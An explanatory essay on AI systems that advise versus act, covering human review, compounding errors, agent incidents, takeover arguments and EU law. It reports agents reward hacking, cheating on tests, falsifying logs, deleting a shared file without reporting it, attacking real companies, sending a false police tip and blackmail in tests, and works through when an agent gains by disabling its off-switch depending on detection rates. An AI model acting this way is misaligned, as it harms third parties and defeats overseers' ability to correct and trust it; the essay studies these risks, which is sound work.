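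People and AI working together tended to do better than either alone when people were better at the task than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. People who are good at a task can presumably also tell when to ignore the AI.

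This weakens the case for human review, because organisations mostly adopt software for tasks it does better than their staff. The experiments were done before mid-2023, and models have since improved so much that they now outperform reviewers at many more tasks. Most of the experiments measured average performance, though, and the point of a reviewer may be to prevent a few terrible mistakes, even if that means more small ones.

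Suppose that software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong. A reviewer catches 70% of the wrong ones and mistakenly refuses 5% of the right ones. The review stops 14 errors but also blocks 49 good recommendations, so it is worthwhile only if acting on a bad recommendation does at least three and a half times as much harm as refusing a good one. That is probably true of bombing a building but not of filtering spam. Review becomes much more worthwhile if a refusal sends the case to a second check instead of settling it, because the 49 mistaken refusals then only cause delays.

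The second check has to use different evidence from the first. After the Minab strike, the military and Palantir, the company behind Maven, made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and analysts get more public information about civilian activity nearby. The public information is probably more valuable, since a photograph of children outside a building doesn't depend on what the military database lists there. Maven still can't correct the databases.

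Organisations also need to find out how often their reviewers catch mistakes. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards, whether a person or a machine made the decision. One way to test reviewers is to plant mistakes. Airports insert images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them. A hospital could add wrong recommendations to a doctor's queue, count how many the doctor approved, and stop those before they reached a patient.

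The hospital could then compare the doctor's error rate with the rate above which asking a person stops being worthwhile, as in the off-switch game. Appointing a reviewer, as some laws require, doesn't measure that reviewer's error rate. The planted mistakes would need to be as subtle as real ones, or the test would underestimate how often reviewers miss mistakes.

Planting mistakes can only test whether reviewers catch errors that somebody already knows are errors. In the intensive-care example, the two advisers gave a false warning about extra care. Even a doctor with plenty of time, full authority and the willingness to refuse would have had nothing to check that forecast against.

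## What changes when the system carries out the act

Even a careless reviewer delays the action. The false report about the Chinese ship did no lasting harm partly because officials had time to look at the evidence before the boarding. When software acts on its own judgement, a mistake takes effect before anyone has reason to doubt it.

When a system carries out its own decisions, one error can take effect many times. Suppose a shop's software wrongly approves some refunds, and nobody notices for an hour. If a clerk has to sign each refund and signs a wrong one every ten minutes, the shop pays six wrong refunds. If the software issues a wrong refund every second, the shop pays 3,600. A report can also reach many people at once, as the forecast of a bank run does, but its readers react at different times and some ignore it, whereas copies of a program all make the same mistake.

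Acting also causes side effects that nobody asked for. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. If it had only recommended the deletion, its judgement would have been just as bad, but somebody might have recognised the file before it was deleted.

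### A hundred steps

An acting system often works through a long series of steps, each depending on the ones before. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps with a 1% chance of an error at each, and any uncorrected error spoils the result. The chance of finishing without an error is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Software that wrote 100 separate reports with the same error rate would also make one mistake on average, but each mistake would spoil only one report.

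Checkpoints help, though less than one might hope:

| Checking | Chance of a clean run |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| One check after step 50 that catches and repairs half the errors so far | 47% |
| A check after every step that catches and repairs half the errors | 61% |
| A check after every step that catches and repairs nine errors in ten | 90% |

If a system makes an error on 1% of steps, a reviewer who checks every step and catches half the errors cuts the rate to 0.5%. The chance of completing 100 steps without an uncaught error is then 0.995^100, or about 61%, so even with a hundred checks per run, about four runs in ten still contain an uncaught error.

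Real errors aren't independent. An agent that sees a step fail can go back and try something else, which makes long tasks safer than the formula suggests. But an agent that starts from a false assumption may make dozens of errors as a result. The table also assumes that the reviewer can fix every error they catch, which isn't true of a payment that has left the country.

Errors also compound inside a report if the software reasons through a hundred steps to reach its answer. A reader who finds the flaw can discard the report, but an agent has already changed something at every step.

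### Learning to get results

Developers can train an acting system on the results of its actions, but it may then learn to pursue outcomes nobody wanted. Suppose a programming agent earns a point whenever its code passes a set of tests. Repairing the code properly works 40% of the time, while altering the tests always works. Through reinforcement learning, the agent will therefore learn to alter the tests, which AI researchers call reward hacking.

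The forecaster who exaggerated to get a better Brier score had the same kind of incentive, but could influence events only through readers. An agent can often directly change the thing that determines its score, and it gets feedback within seconds on whether this worked. According to Faisal, research that the AI company Anthropic published in August 2026 found that models that learned to cheat in training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

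The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It scores each of 20 models by the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. Two of Google's newest models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6%. According to Faisal, the two highest rates were 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

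A company that gave an agent a thousand such tasks a day would therefore get about eight cheated results from the best model and more than six hundred from the worst. That difference is far too large to be noise, but smaller differences between models may be noise. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, but it pays for the public ones itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

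The rates depend heavily on the task. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 hacking exercises and audited every run. The models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, so they solved only 26.1% of the exercises without cheating. Earlier audits of similar exercises had found cheating in 0.3% of logs and 3.4% of successful runs. Part of this gap may come from differences in how closely the auditors looked.

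Kouremetis also tried telling the models not to cheat. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, lowered the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more under some of the instructions, and much of the remaining cheating shifted from looking up answers online to probing the test infrastructure. A ban in the instructions is easy to add and clearly worth having, but it is a poor substitute for making the forbidden action impossible.

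### Agents that left their tests

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest outside account. METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a researcher from another organisation to OpenAI for a total of six days. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

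OpenAI had unintentionally given many of these agents impossible tasks, so they looked for another way to get a passing score. They soon had answers that would have passed, but they assumed that the automatic scorer would also read the record of their work and disqualify them. Because of this assumption, hundreds of agents attacked another company, mainly, it seems, to find out how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built that check, but none of the agents had managed to test whether it existed.

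METR's data is missing some of the agents' messages, and there were so many long transcripts that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The broad outline is probably sound, since it rests on the original messages, but the exact counts are less certain.

In September, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. One model, Claude Opus 4.7, correctly identified its target as a real company. It attacked anyway, assuming the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. Another, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 systems installed it.

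Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that their surroundings were simulated, but it later withdrew this description. When its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way, discounting evidence that would have required them to stop. This seems right. A demolition crew that hears voices inside a building is still at fault if it carries on because the client said the building was empty.

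One unreleased model stopped its attack when it recognised that its target was real. But when Anthropic reran the incident, the model usually kept going, so the original outcome may have been luck. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer Claude models.

The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that this OpenAI model carried out forbidden attacks more often than two of its predecessors, sometimes using fake identities to deceive software developers. AISI simulated every action, so the result describes what the model attempts. It had also switched off the model's cybersecurity safeguards, so ordinary users would probably see less of this behavior.

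Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) covers milder cases on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Claude submitted forms it should not have, got around restrictions on data, and exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Anthropic judged the effects minimal.

In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. According to Anderson's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model was inventing and performing example tasks on random web pages when it reached a police site about unsolved murders and filled in the form for witnesses. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, in which the model said it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description,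 though the page contained no description. Claude's instructions ruled out logging in, buying things and entering personal data, but didn't mention forms. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it.

### Which harms needed the power to act

The break-ins depended on the OpenAI agents' ability to act. If the agents had been able only to write reports, someone at OpenAI would have had to read and approve a proposal to attack Hugging Face, which is hard to imagine. The same is true of the deleted file. A proposal to do something outrageous is easy to refuse, so even a tired and poorly informed reviewer would be a strong safeguard against harms of this kind.

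The police tip is a less clear case. The report was false and could have done harm only if a detective had believed it. Sending it to a reader who had not asked for it was the only step for which Claude needed the power to act. If Claude had shown the same sentence to the engineer running the test, nothing would have happened.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face also coordinated through text. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, which often passed on parts of them. An agent that could only write messages could have done this job equally well, because the agents reading them could act. A company gains little safety by keeping its AI adviser away from all machinery if other AI systems carry out whatever the adviser writes.

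The bank run, the hospital's self-confirming survival forecast and the near-boarding of the ship did not require a system that could act. In each case, the system's output was a plausible claim that the reader couldn't easily check. Taking away a system's ability to act is therefore most effective at preventing harms that a person would recognise as wrong, and much less effective at preventing harms from decisions that look good at the time.

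### From goals to catastrophe

The incidents so far have been recoverable. A well-known argument holds that more capable acting systems could cause a catastrophe that isn't:

1. Developers will build AI systems that plan and act more effectively than people do.
2. Some of these systems will be goal-directed.
3. They will have the means to pursue their goals.
4. Resources and continued operation help with almost any goal, so these systems will try to secure both.
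5. This will bring them into conflict with people, who will fail to stop them.

The fourth claim comes from Steve Omohundro, who argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that even a robot built to play chess would, without special precautions, resist being switched off, break into other machines and acquire resources, because doing so would help it win. Stuart Russell made the point about shutdown in *Human Compatible* (2019) with the example of a robot that can't fetch coffee if it is switched off. Bengio and colleagues combined this reasoning with the first three claims in their 2025 paper on superintelligent agents.

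Agents have now organised an attack lasting days, which weakens the sceptics' old objection that AI isn't capable enough. A better objection is that planning well doesn't by itself provide factories, soldiers or anyone's cooperation. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn against treating exceptional performance on a cognitive task as evidence of a complete path to extinction. They add that much more limited systems can still be hard to control if enough people connect them to important decisions.

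The claim about goals is more contested. Fortune (2026) quotes a critic who objected to the phrase "going rogue" because Anthropic's agents "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". Anthropic's findings partly support this objection, since all four incidents involved a single model pursuing its assigned exercise, with no sign of a further goal. But nobody had told Claude to attack a real company. An agent that pursues an assigned task with too little regard for anything else is still goal-directed enough for the argument to apply. Anthropic has also described tests in which models worked against a user's instructions, for example to protect another model.

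Developers could withhold a system's means to act, and for many uses they should. To do this, they need to know what the system can reach. Anthropic believed that its models were offline, and OpenAI believed that its agents couldn't communicate.

Omohundro argues that an agent has a reason to resist shutdown, but other reasons may outweigh it. For example, if an agent has a 90% chance of finishing its task when left on, and a 10% chance of being switched off by its operators first, its overall chance of finishing is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. Disabling the switch would raise this to 90%, but operators who noticed the attempt would shut the agent down. If they notice 5% of attempts, disabling the switch gives the agent an 85.5% chance of finishing, so it is worth trying. If they notice 20%, the chance drops to 72%, so the agent does better by leaving the switch alone.

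An agent whose only goal is this task should therefore not tamper with the switch if its operators are more likely to catch it trying than to switch it off anyway. Under this argument, good monitoring protects the switch, but that protection weakens as the agent gets better at avoiding detection. A short task such as fetching coffee also gives an agent little reason to accumulate resources.

Some of the predicted behaviour appeared on a small scale in 2026. Mythos 5 needed a phone number to register an email address, so it looked for money, including cryptocurrency, to buy one. When this failed, it found a free email service. This was resource-seeking in Omohundro's sense, but it stopped as soon as the task no longer required money. Some of the OpenAI agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the group, which is hard to reconcile with a simple drive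 for self-preservation.

Self-preserving behaviour may also have a different cause. Claude models resorted to blackmail in earlier tests, and Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic traced this to internet text portraying AI as evil and interested in its own survival. Anthropic says it has removed the behaviour from newer models. If imitation was the cause, self-preservation in today's models is weak evidence for Omohundro's argument, and developers can train it away. The argument would still apply to a system trained without such text, provided it planned far enough ahead.

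The step from conflict to catastrophe has the least evidence behind it. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a harmful process would have to spread, outlast every attempt to stop it, and then defeat every attempt at recovery, and that each step needs its own argument. People live in many places under very different conditions, so even an unprecedented disaster might not kill everyone. Sienicki and Sienicki treat permanent loss of human control as a separate outcome that could happen gradually and without any disaster.

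An argument with several steps can be less likely to hold than any one of its steps. If, for illustration, each of the five claims had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, all five would have a 33% chance of being true together. Someone who found every step "quite likely" might easily think the conclusion was too. Even so, 33% would be an alarming chance of catastrophe, and the calculation covers only this route. People could also use the same systems to cause a catastrophe deliberately.

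### Language models in war games

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. The models chose their actions from a range of options that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and they could announce one intention and then do something else. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the simulations, but full strategic attacks were rare. No model gave in to its opponent, although some reduced the level of violence.

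The games had no human players for comparison, and they included random accidents that made some actions more severe than the model had chosen. Twenty-one games between three models is also a small sample.

*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared the choices of older models with those of 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The choices were broadly similar but differed significantly on particular actions. Telling the models that the players were strict pacifists made little difference, which suggests that the models were not reasoning much about the people they were meant to represent.

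In the same year, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. In each simulation, copies of one model ran eight fictional countries for 14 days, choosing from 27 actions. The researchers tested five models. All of them tended to escalate, even in a scenario that began without a conflict, but they seldom used nuclear weapons.

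The escalation rates in these studies are weak evidence of how often a model would escalate a real crisis. The researchers wrote the scenarios and the lists of options, and a model trained on thousands of war stories may simply continue the story. The studies are also better evidence about a model's judgement than about the effect of letting it act. A model that favours escalation would give a president bad advice, and the president might take it, but the simulations don't include anyone who could reject the model's choice.

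### Advice and action compared

Harm is usually faster and harder to stop when an AI system acts than when it only advises, but it can be easier to trace. After a bad decision based on advice, the records may show only that a person signed an order, whereas an agent's log can show every command, provided the agent can't change it. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, so an organisation that relies on logs has to store them where its agents can't reach them.

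| | Harm through advice | Harm through action |
|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | As fast as people respond, from hours for a bank run to years for a biased risk score | As fast as the connected systems allow, often seconds |
| **Scale** | Depends on how many people follow the advice | Depends on what the system can reach and how many copies are running |
| **Reversibility** | Anyone can discard the advice until somebody acts on it | Some steps are permanent before anyone knows about them |
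| **Traceability** | Poor if the records show the decision but not the advice behind it | Good if the logs are complete and the system can't alter them |

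## Why advisory systems are turned into acting ones

Organisations could avoid much of the harm that acting systems cause by letting AI only advise. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which Gwern wrote in 2016 in reply to Karnofsky's proposal to build tool AIs instead of agents, gives the fullest version of a well-known argument that this won't last. It argues that acting is faster and cheaper than waiting for approval, and that systems that act also learn more. It adds that a short program can turn a good predictor into an agent, and that organisations that let AI act will overtake those that don't.

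### The price of approval

Gwern starts from Amdahl's law, a rule in computing which implies that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts come to take up most of the time. Suppose a person needs ten minutes to approve each loan that a bank's software has assessed:

| Software's time per loan | Total with approval | Total without approval | Slowdown from approval |
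|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 10 minutes | 2 times |
| 1 minute | 11 minutes | 1 minute | 11 times |
| 6 seconds | 10.1 minutes | 6 seconds | 101 times |

The person works at the same speed throughout, but the bank gains more and more by doing without them as the software improves.

Gwern also describes how this happened in "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes, even misclicks, increasingly decided games, and people now mainly prepare the openings.

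AI companies are handing over their own research in a similar way. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how often the company's agents finish tasks that researchers give them. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), in October agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human intervention, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the improvement may come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks to delegate. Success also varies by task. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

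Doubling an agent's success rate can much more than double the time it saves. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour, and the researcher redoes whatever failed. At a 23% success rate, delegating saves an average of 11 minutes per task. At 46%, it saves 53 minutes. At 95%, the researcher would spend only 39 minutes per task, but 30 of those would be spent checking, so the check would be the obvious next thing to cut.

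There is little good data on how much work people hand over entirely to AI. The Rundown AI reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. But "leading" means doing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair, and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. Removing that request for approval would have taken very little work.

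Approval is still worth paying for when mistakes are expensive enough. If it costs $5 per decision and prevents one serious mistake in every 1,000 decisions, it pays for itself if such a mistake costs more than $5,000. If better software makes these mistakes a hundred times rarer, the threshold rises to $500,000. A bank might then stop approving small loans individually, but an army would still have good reason to approve missile strikes. Gwern accepts that fear of rare disasters, or of failures that hit many systems at once, may slow or stop the adoption of agents. However, organisations tend to count only the costs they bear themselves. A trading firm that crashes a market pays for only part of the damage, so it is likely to drop approval too early.

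### Learning by acting

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, even at prediction, because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose a toxicologist wants to know which of 1,000 increasing doses of a drug is the first to harm cells. A system that learns from randomly chosen doses needs on the order of a thousand results to find it. A system that picks each dose can test the middle one, discard half the range, and repeat, which takes about ten tests.

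Gwern's best-known example is AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. It first learned to predict the moves in records of human games, which brought it to the level of a professional. It then became superhuman by playing against itself and trying positions that the records didn't contain.

Gwern also gives a short proof that an agent can do at least as well as any tool. An agent can always restrict itself to communicating, so its extra options can't lower the best result available to it, provided it learns when not to use them. The proof is correct, but it covers only the best achievable performance, not how much better agents are in practice or how much harm they do while learning.

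Most of the essay's examples require no power over the outside world. They involve choosing which part of an image to examine, how long to calculate, or which training examples to request. AlphaGo controlled only a simulated board, and the toxicologist could read the software's choice of dose and run the test personally. A company could therefore keep much of the learning advantage and still approve every action that affects anyone. It would lose more of that advantage where simulations are poor and approving each experiment takes longer than running it.

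Learning by trial and error also requires a way to tell whether a trial worked. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and on open-ended tasks. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that leading agents wrote. The advantage of acting is probably largest in programming, games and mathematics, where a computer can check thousands of attempts an hour.

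### Turning a predictor into an agent

Karnofsky's tool and agent differed only in whether the program displayed the best action or carried it out. Anyone with access to a good predictor can write the missing part:

1. List the available actions.
2. Ask the predictor what will happen after each one.
3. Carry out the action with the best forecast.
4. Add the result to the records and start again.

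Suppose a shop sells an item that costs it $5. The predictor forecasts daily sales of 120 at a price of $8, 100 at $9 and 75 at $10, which means profits of $360, $400 and $375. A program picks the most profitable price, $9, and queries the predictor again the next day. Together they form a system that pursues profit, even though the predictor itself has no preference for it. LawZero's safety guarantees for its predictor don't cover agents that developers build on top of it.

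An advisory tool might recommend that it be allowed to act. *Tools want to become agents* argues that the best plan for reaching a goal will make good use of everything the owner has, including the AI. If a shopkeeper asked how to run the shop, an honest tool could answer that the AI should set the prices. It wouldn't need a hidden goal to say so, and the shopkeeper might well agree.

But a good predictor can still make a poor agent, because picking the highest forecast favours forecasts that are too high. Suppose 100 business plans would each earn $1,000, and the predictor's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of $100. The highest of the 100 forecasts will be about $1,250 on average. If the plans differ in quality, a short program that picks the highest forecast may choose a badly overestimated plan over a better one. An agent that sets prices every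 day can learn from results that fall short of its forecasts, but an agent that chooses a single merger has no chance to do so. The program is therefore most convincing for small, repeated decisions.

*LLMs as a planning overhang*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the concern that advisory language models are accumulating planning ability that would make later agents suddenly powerful. It considers speeding up research on agents so that they arrive before too much of this ability builds up. That makes sense only if people are certain to build such agents anyway, because otherwise the faster research would make them more likely to be built.

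### Rivals who let AI act

Suppose two companies each earn 10 if both keep human approval and 8 if both drop it, because of the cost of accidents. If only one drops it, that company earns 13 and the other earns 5. Each company gains 3 by dropping approval, whatever its rival does, so both drop it and earn 8 instead of 10. A penalty of more than 3 for dropping approval would reverse the incentive.

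A company in this position can race ahead while sincerely asking for rules that bind everyone. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that in September OpenAI described how AI was speeding up its research, while its chief scientist called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Demand also plays a part. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that AI companies build agents because it makes business sense and their users want them.

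The possible gains are large. According to The Rundown AI, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, and that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. However, METR didn't run a controlled experiment, and its estimate doesn't separate the benefit of letting AI act from the benefit of AI advice.

*In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research*, a LessWrong post by Steve, argues that competition isn't a good reason to give up on oracles. If someone can build a safe and honest oracle, as the post assumes, people could ask it how to build a better oracle or a safe agent. Steve also argues that building safe agents instead wouldn't avoid the coordination problem, because somebody will always want to try a more powerful and less safe design. Society will have to stop people at some point, and Steve thinks that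 stopping at oracles would be easier, because outsiders could more easily check that a highly capable system only displays things on a screen than that its actions have a low enough impact.

In 2022, Steve added a note that the post contains errors and no longer reflects his thinking. The argument about advice still seems right, since good advice on safeguards would be valuable even if it gained only a few years. The argument about rules is weaker, because an employee who types in whatever the screen displays satisfies the rule. One commenter warned that people who are technically in the loop may make little difference. Steve also hoped that an oracle would be technically harder to turn into a dangerous agent, but admitted that this depends on how developers build it and who has access. Anyone who can ask it unlimited questions could run the shop's four-step program.

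Kapoor and colleagues give a different reason to doubt that agents will quickly take over. They expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit AI's effects more than AI's capabilities do. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years. If a trial takes eight years, cutting a month of human review shortens the process by about 1%. By Amdahl's law, human approval therefore adds little delay here, although it greatly slows high-frequency trading. Some laws also limit how far organisations can hand decisions over to software.

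This is a good argument against expecting the same pace everywhere. But AI laboratories face few of these obstacles in their own research, and hospitals may still hand over their decisions eventually, even if they do it slowly.

### A regulator that can't do without its adviser

*On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2023) describes how an advisory system could become an acting one at a financial regulator. The account is a projection. At the time, most authorities seemed to use AI only for routine forecasting, basic analysis and simple data processing.

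A financial regulator starts with AI advice on everyday matters such as fraud and compliance, where data are plentiful, rules are stable and mistakes do little harm. Supervisors check the advice closely, and their corrections improve the system. The system keeps giving correct advice and costs much less than staff, so managers give it harder work. The regulator has no competitors, but it has to supervise banks that are adopting AI faster, and Danielsson and Uthemann don't think it can stay cautious.

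Trust earned on routine work then extends to financial crises, where it is much less justified. A typical rich country has a systemic crisis in one year out of 43. If crisis years were independent, an official would have about a 62% chance of never seeing one in a 20-year career. Crises also differ in their details, so a thousand correct compliance reports are weak evidence that the system will give good advice in the next crisis.

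In a crisis, the system may present one option that looks sensible and others that look disastrous. Officials are free to refuse, but they may not understand the system's model of the financial system and may have no other analysis to use. Danielsson and Uthemann conclude that restricting AI to advice "will not be sustainable", because the AI will in effect be making the decisions. This can happen even if nobody gives the software the power to act. The regulator is then like the manager described earlier who signs whatever a better-informed subordinate proposes, except that the regulator has also become less able to do the job alone.

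Today an exchange can halt trading during a flash crash, but Danielsson and Uthemann warn that officials may consider it too dangerous to switch off an AI system that performs vital functions. Suppose a regulator uses such a system, and a tenth of the staff who can do the work by hand leave each year without being replaced. After ten years, about a third remain. Suppose the system's flaws cost $20 million a year, while the cost of replacing it has risen from $10 million a year to $50 million. Switching it off was the right choice at first, but the regulator will now keep it, although its flaws are as bad as ever.

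One recommendation is that regulators use different AI systems from the banks and consult several vendors on important questions. This would give officials a second opinion, but someone must still be able to judge between conflicting answers. Regular exercises without the AI would help preserve that ability. The projection is most plausible for a regulator that does neither, which could easily happen after budget cuts.

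### Losing control without deciding to

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends this kind of argument to whole societies. Governments and companies have served people partly because they needed workers, soldiers, taxpayers and customers. As AI takes over more of these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. This can happen without any AI seizing power or anyone deciding to give it up. Each replacement may save money or improve a service, and people see that they have lost influence only when they try to change what institutions do.

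Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, argues that this could happen even if AI acted entirely in people's interests. Past a certain point, people would get worse results by making their own decisions, so they would stop and then lose the skills needed to start again. Krook compares the outcome to a conservatorship, in which a guardian decides for an adult who can't. Krook treats lost autonomy as a harm that no benefit can make up for, which is too strong as a general rule. People give up some control whenever they hire a surgeon or a pilot, and most are glad to. The regulator's loss is more worrying because it couldn't take back control of its decisions.

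A gradual process gives people many opportunities to stop it. If a handover takes ten steps and people have a 20% chance of permanently refusing each one, it has only an 11% chance of being completed. But if they reconsider each refused step a year later, with the same chance of refusing again, the handover will eventually be completed. If it was planned at one step a year, it would take about twelve and a half years on average instead of ten. Slow institutions therefore protect human control only if some of their refusals are lasting.

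### How advice-only systems could prove themselves

An experiment could test whether advice-only systems can compete by giving the same model the same work in two groups of similar offices. In one group, the software would act without approval. In the other, it would make recommendations and a person would decide. The comparison would have to include wages, delays, the cost of repairing mistakes and any harm to outsiders. Planted errors could show whether people were reviewing the recommendations, because if they approved everything within seconds, the software would in effect be acting in both groups.

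The trial would also need to run long enough to include rare failures. If unapproved action caused a disaster once in every 1,000 years of an office's work, a one-year trial with 100 offices would have about a 90% chance of missing it, and acting would look better than it was. Insurance prices could also provide evidence. If insurers charged much more to cover unsupervised systems, and companies that kept approval also kept their customers, approval would be paying for itself.

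Researchers could test Gwern's claim about intelligence by training one system only on fixed records, as LawZero plans to do, and letting another with the same computing power learn by acting. Both would then forecast new events that neither could influence. If the system trained on records did equally well, developers who wanted good forecasts would have much less reason to build agents.

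## How civil law separates advice from decision

Lawmakers who want people to make important decisions have to define when a person has made one. Suppose a lender receives 200 loan applications a day. Its software scores each applicant and recommends refusing anyone below 600. A clerk can overrule the software but confirms every recommendation. Officially, the software advises and the clerk decides, although in Aghion and Tirole's terms the clerk has only formal authority. European and American laws treat this clerk very differently.

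### The credit score that was a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. A company may make such a decision only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their side and contest the decision.

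The word "solely" seems to exempt the lender, since a clerk takes part in every decision. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, closed much of this gap in December 2023 with *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called the SCHUFA judgment. The case concerned a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data behind this information. SCHUFA gave her the score and a rough account of its methods, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

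The Court rejected this defence. The German court hearing the case had found that the bank refuses the loan "in almost all cases" when a consumer's score is too low. The Court held that producing a score that plays such a "determining role" is itself an automated decision, so the agency falls under Article 22 even though the bank is the one that refuses the loan.

The Court was worried about a gap in the law. A bank generally can't explain a refusal because it doesn't know how the agency calculated the score. The agency does know, but if it decided nothing, it wouldn't have to explain anything to the applicant, who would then learn nothing from either company.

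If the clerk's scores come from an outside agency, a record of confirming every one is strong evidence that they play a determining role. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* notes that the judgment covers scores that are decisive without being the only factor, so it would make little difference if the clerk also glanced at each applicant's payslips. The finding also concerned refusals, so if a bank studied its high scorers carefully but routinely turned away the low ones, the score would still determine the outcome for the people it turned away.

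A lender that runs its own software is a harder case. The Court's argument about the gap involved three parties, but here one company both produces the score and makes the final decision. The lender could still claim that its decisions aren't solely automated because a clerk takes part in each one. It would be odd if the clerk's involvement mattered when the score was produced in-house but not when it came from another company, though the judgment doesn't settle the point.

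### A reviewer who is able to refuse

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include most software that assesses people's creditworthiness. An overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 14 also names automation bias, which overseers must be able to stay aware of, particularly when a system provides information or recommendations for human decisions. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

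The clerk could satisfy all of this without ever overruling a score. Article 14 gives reviewers the means to refuse, but nobody has to show that they use them. Awareness of automation bias is also weak protection, because doctors with 20 hours of AI training still did much worse when ChatGPT's advice contained errors.

The rule is stricter for software that identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police, border and asylum authorities. Even so, two people comparing the same blurry photograph may well make the same mistake.

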